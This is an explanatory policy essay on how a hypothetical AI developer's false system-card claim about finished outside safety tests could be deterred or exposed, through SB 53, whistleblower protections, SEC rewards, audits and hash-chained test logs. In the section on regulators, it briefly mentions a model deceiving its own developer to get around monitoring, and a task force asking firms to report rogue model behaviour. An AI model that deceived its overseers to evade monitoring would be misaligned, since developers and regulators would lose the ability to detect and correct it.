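If a law punishes false statements but not silence, even an honest company can reduce its legal risk by publishing less. Suppose a careful developer makes 200 factual claims in a system card, each with a 0.5% chance of containing a material error. It should expect one such error per card. SB 53's good-faith exception would probably protect it from a penalty, but it might still have to pay lawyers to show that it had been careful. It could avoid much of this risk by making 20 claims instead.

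Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar effect when courts make mistakes. The risk of being wrongly punished discourages people from taking part in a useful activity at all. Here, that activity is telling the public about dangerous technology. If an executive admits in an interview that a model's safeguards worry her, outsiders can compare her claim with the company's records, which they can't do if she declines to answer.

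Customers can discourage developers from withholding test results if they assume that unpublished results are bad. A developer with good results would then publish them to distinguish itself from developers with bad ones, and the developer with the next-best results would follow for the same reason. This works for things that buyers know to ask about, such as a used car's service history, but it works less well for biological weapons tests, because most of Lab A's customers would never notice that a system card left out those tests.

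The better answer is to make disclosure mandatory, as SB 53 does with its transparency reports. Because a missing report carries the same maximum penalty as a false one, Lab A can't avoid the problem by omitting its outside tests. It must either admit that the tests were incomplete or mislead people about them.

Lab A might still try to avoid penalties through vague wording. It could write, "Outside experts contributed to our assessment of biological risks," without saying how many tests they finished. The attorney general could argue that this is a half-truth or that it doesn't describe the extent of the experts' involvement, but would have to persuade a court. New York's new office could require Lab A to report test dates and unfinished tests, which would make it much harder for the lab to be vague.

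Mandatory reports also don't cover everything worth knowing. Interviews, blog posts and early warnings from researchers are mostly voluntary, so the incentive to say less remains strongest there. A developer might avoid optional tests, since it can't misstate a result that doesn't exist. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring more in the reports, but they can't anticipate every danger that a researcher might notice.

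The law could also reduce the penalty for companies that correct their own false statements. Polinsky and Shavell propose charging offenders who report themselves slightly less than the penalty they would otherwise expect. If Lab A faced a one in three chance of a $180 million fine, its expected penalty would be $60 million, so it would save $1 million on average by confessing and paying $59 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes similar safe harbors, which reduce penalties for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and fix them, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases.

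Such an offer would do little under SB 53 because Lab A's expected penalty for one violation is only about $333,000. Confessing could also trigger the $560 million investor claim, which California's attorney general has no power to waive.

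## How could a false safety statement be discovered?

People who worked on a company's safety tests are the most likely to expose a lie about them. Regulators mostly read summaries that the company writes, and outsiders can examine only its publications and the models it releases. An auditor who could read the test records and question the testers might catch many lies, but no American law requires such an audit before 2028.

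Financial fraud comes to light in a similar way. In a 2010 study of frauds at large American companies, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed about 17% of cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

### What employees can report

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, or to a superior who can investigate it. SB 53 made false statements about catastrophic risk unlawful, so the protection now covers reports of those too, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the legal research institute LawAI. If an accountant at Lab A noticed that the outside experts had billed for only half of the planned work, they could go to the attorney general. The accountant would need reasonable cause to believe the system card was false, but not proof.

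SB 53 gives additional rights to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. The Labor Code section (as reproduced by FindLaw) lets them report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or another covered employee with authority to investigate, but it does not list journalists. It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could include anyone who works on information security, or only part of a company's safety team.

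Large developers must also let covered employees report problems anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. However, the employee may not stay anonymous for long. If only five people at Lab A knew that the experts had stopped early, the managers could easily guess who had complained.

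An employee can sue if the company punishes them for a protected report. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. A judge can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers too small to deter a large developer.

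SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors. Earlier drafts covered contractors and board members, but legislators removed both groups in amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies feared that too many people could use the protections unfairly or reveal trade secrets. But AI companies rely heavily on contractors, and the law leaves out the experts who know best that Lab A's tests were never finished. If they reported this, Lab A could stop hiring them or threaten to sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

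Any employee can report a false safety statement before anyone is hurt. The Public Press is therefore too pessimistic about such statements when it argues that SB 53 mostly protects people who report harm that has already happened.

### Rewards from the SEC

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected in a case if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Both employees and contractors can qualify, and whistleblowers can remain anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. If the SEC collected the full $120 million it could seek from Lab A, a whistleblower could receive $12–36 million. SB 53's protections might not make up for a ruined career, but an award that large might.

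Rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of what the government recovers. The figures don't prove that the rewards caused the difference, since health care differs from other industries in other ways.

The SEC can pay a whistleblower only if Lab A broke securities law, so reporting a lie that didn't matter to investors would earn no reward. SB 53 offers no rewards.

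### The complaint about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements

A company can also use contracts to keep people quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce such promises.

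In July 2024, unnamed whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to SEC rewards. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

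The SEC prohibits anyone from hindering people who want to report possible securities violations to it, and it has enforced this rule against private companies. In 2023, for example, the energy company Monolith Resources agreed to pay $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees waive whistleblower awards. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case against OpenAI, so nobody has established whether its agreements broke the rule.

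SB 53 now bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. But the Public Press points out that the law does not address threats to take back a departing employee's shares, which can be worth far more than a salary.

### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May, with sponsors from both parties. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the bill would protect current employees, former employees and independent contractors. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security without showing that anyone had broken a law or that the danger could kill 50 people. Lab A's outside experts could therefore report the unfinished tests if they reasonably thought the release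 was dangerous.

Congress has not passed the bill. In June 2026 the tracker wtfvote.us listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee as the latest action. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and her co-authors considered this the best chance of a vote.

### What regulators can see

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists only four kinds. Three involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deceiving the public about tests is not one of the four, so a company does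 not have to report it as an incident. A report needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

The confidential summaries of risks from internal use give the office more information, but the company writes them and does not have to attach test records. SB 53 does not expressly give the office the right to inspect those records. LawAI adds that the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior.

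The attorney general, the FTC and the SEC can demand records with subpoenas or similar orders. They need some reason to investigate, and a company may resist, as California alleges OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Investigators also need to understand what they receive. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reported that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert to help assess the reports it receives. An investigator would not need much expertise to tell that Lab A's completion date was false, but a claim that the tests were adequate would be much harder to assess.

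Federal agencies have more technical staff but little power to inspect. A June 2026 order lets developers give national security agencies early access to their models most capable of cyberattacks. The review is voluntary and the government cannot use it to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In October, a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their models, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Neither measure gives officials a general right to read test logs.

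The European Commission can demand documents from an AI provider and run its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code if necessary. No American agency appears to have both the staff and a standing right to do this.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare a system card with the company's safety framework and may find that the card omits a required test or reports a score above the framework's limit. The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex began with this kind of comparison. But such a comparison only checks one company document against another. If Lab A promises in its framework to complete certain tests and falsely reports in its card that it did, the two documents will still agree.

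Outsiders can also test the released model. Suppose Lab A claimed that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. If that were true, a researcher who sent 300 similar requests should get about three answers. If the model answered 30, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Lab A might reply that the researcher used different requests, or that it had changed the safeguards since publishing the card. Some of the most important tests cannot be repeated this way because they use versions of a model without safeguards, which the public never receives.

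Testing a model today cannot show what the lab did before releasing it. If Lab A's model is harmless, every outside test will support the card's conclusion, even though the card's statement about completed tests is false.

The testers' own publications are a better source. SecureBio, for example, published the dates when it had access to versions of GPT-5.5. If Lab A's experts also published their access dates and the tests they had planned, a careful reader could spot the lie without inside information. Lab A could prevent this by requiring its approval for anything the experts publish.

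### Which laws and bills require outside audits?

The Illinois audit requirement is the first of its kind, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, described how the audit would work. The auditor would need technical expertise in frontier model safety and could have no financial interest in the developer. The developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and explain which information the audit covered. The lead auditor would sign the report, and the developer would publish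 a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

California has twice come close to requiring audits. SB 1047 would have required annual audits starting in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators later cut an audit requirement from SB 53.

The White House has obtained voluntary promises instead. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

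A coalition argued that audits must be mandatory and independent, because voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, in a September letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Several federal proposals would go further than the White House promises. A House draft from June would require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three newer bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

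| Law or proposal | Outside check | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Annual audit by an independent auditor | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| California, SB 1047 | Annual independent audit from 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California, draft of SB 53 | Independent audits from 2030 | Removed before passage |
| White House accord | An external auditor for each company | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December |
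| Great American AI Act | Audits twice a year | House draft |
| MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | Review by independent verification organizations | Proposed in Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests by government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

### Signed statements and tamper-evident logs

Legislators could also require an executive to sign a statement confirming specific facts in a system card. An executive who signs that the card is true "to the best of my knowledge" has a reason not to ask questions. A better statement would be, "I asked the outside experts, and they confirmed that they completed these tests on 3 May." Lab A's executive would then have to ask the experts or lie personally.

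Another proposal is to make developers keep their original test logs, which SB 53 does not require. The Food and Drug Administration is stricter with drug makers, requiring time-stamped audit trails for many electronic records and prohibiting later changes that obscure the original entry.

A developer can make changes to its log detectable without showing the log to anyone. Software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each day's entries and add it to the next day's. If an employee changes an old date, that day's code changes, and so does every code after it. If Lab A sent the latest code to a regulator each evening, an investigator could later compare the codes with the log and detect the change. The regulator could not reconstruct the test results from the codes.

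This would catch an employee who altered the log after the fact, but not one who entered a false date on the day itself. The outside experts could prevent that by entering the completion date themselves.

### Objections to audits

Audits cost money and take staff away from other work. But the Illinois requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even a $5 million audit would cost less than 1% of revenue. Waiting for an auditor before each release could cost a company more than the audit itself. An annual audit avoids that delay but may not expose a false claim until months after the model is in use.

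Secrecy is a more serious concern, because the results of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and competitors would value a lab's technical methods. The Illinois law lets a developer set security rules for the auditor. The May amendment allowed a company to make auditors read documents on its premises and to restrict copying and note-taking. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but an auditor who cannot keep a copy of the log may have trouble noticing the next year that it has changed.

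Companies also choose and pay their own auditors. An AI auditor that wants to be hired again may hesitate to accuse a client of lying, as Arthur Andersen may have with Enron. The ban on payment for a favorable result only partly solves this problem. A regulator could assign the auditors, or the government could do the work itself, as under the SAFE AI Act. But government evaluators can face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which is meant to be independent, to report informally to a White House office.

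Standards for measuring catastrophic risk are still immature, so an auditor might also give a false sense of security by certifying that a company had followed a weak framework. A clean audit therefore does not prove that a model is safe, but auditors should still check factual details such as the dates in a test log.

### Who would catch Lab A?

Suppose ten employees and six outside experts know that the tests stopped early. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. If all six experts stay silent for fear of losing work, the chance falls to about 40%. If Lab A had faked an internal test that only three people knew about, the chance would be about 14%. The 5% is a guess, and colleagues influence one another, but the example shows why protecting contractors could matter so much.

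A regulator would probably never investigate without a report from one of these people, because Lab A had no incident to disclose and its summaries would repeat the false date. After a report, the attorney general could subpoena the log's backups, the experts' invoices and the record of when their access to the model ended. Comparing these with the log would probably show that the entry was backdated.

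Outsiders would probably not discover the lie unless the experts published their own account. The card is consistent with Lab A's framework, and outsiders could not tell from the released model when the tests ended.

An auditor who only compared the system card with the log would miss the false date, because it appears in both. Calling the outside experts would reveal the truth, but an auditor might not check every test this way. If Lab A recorded 200 tests in a year and the auditor confirmed 20 at random, the chance of checking the false one would be 10%. Requiring auditors to confirm every outside test that a company mentions in a system card would raise the chance of discovery to nearly 100%, as long as the experts answered honestly.
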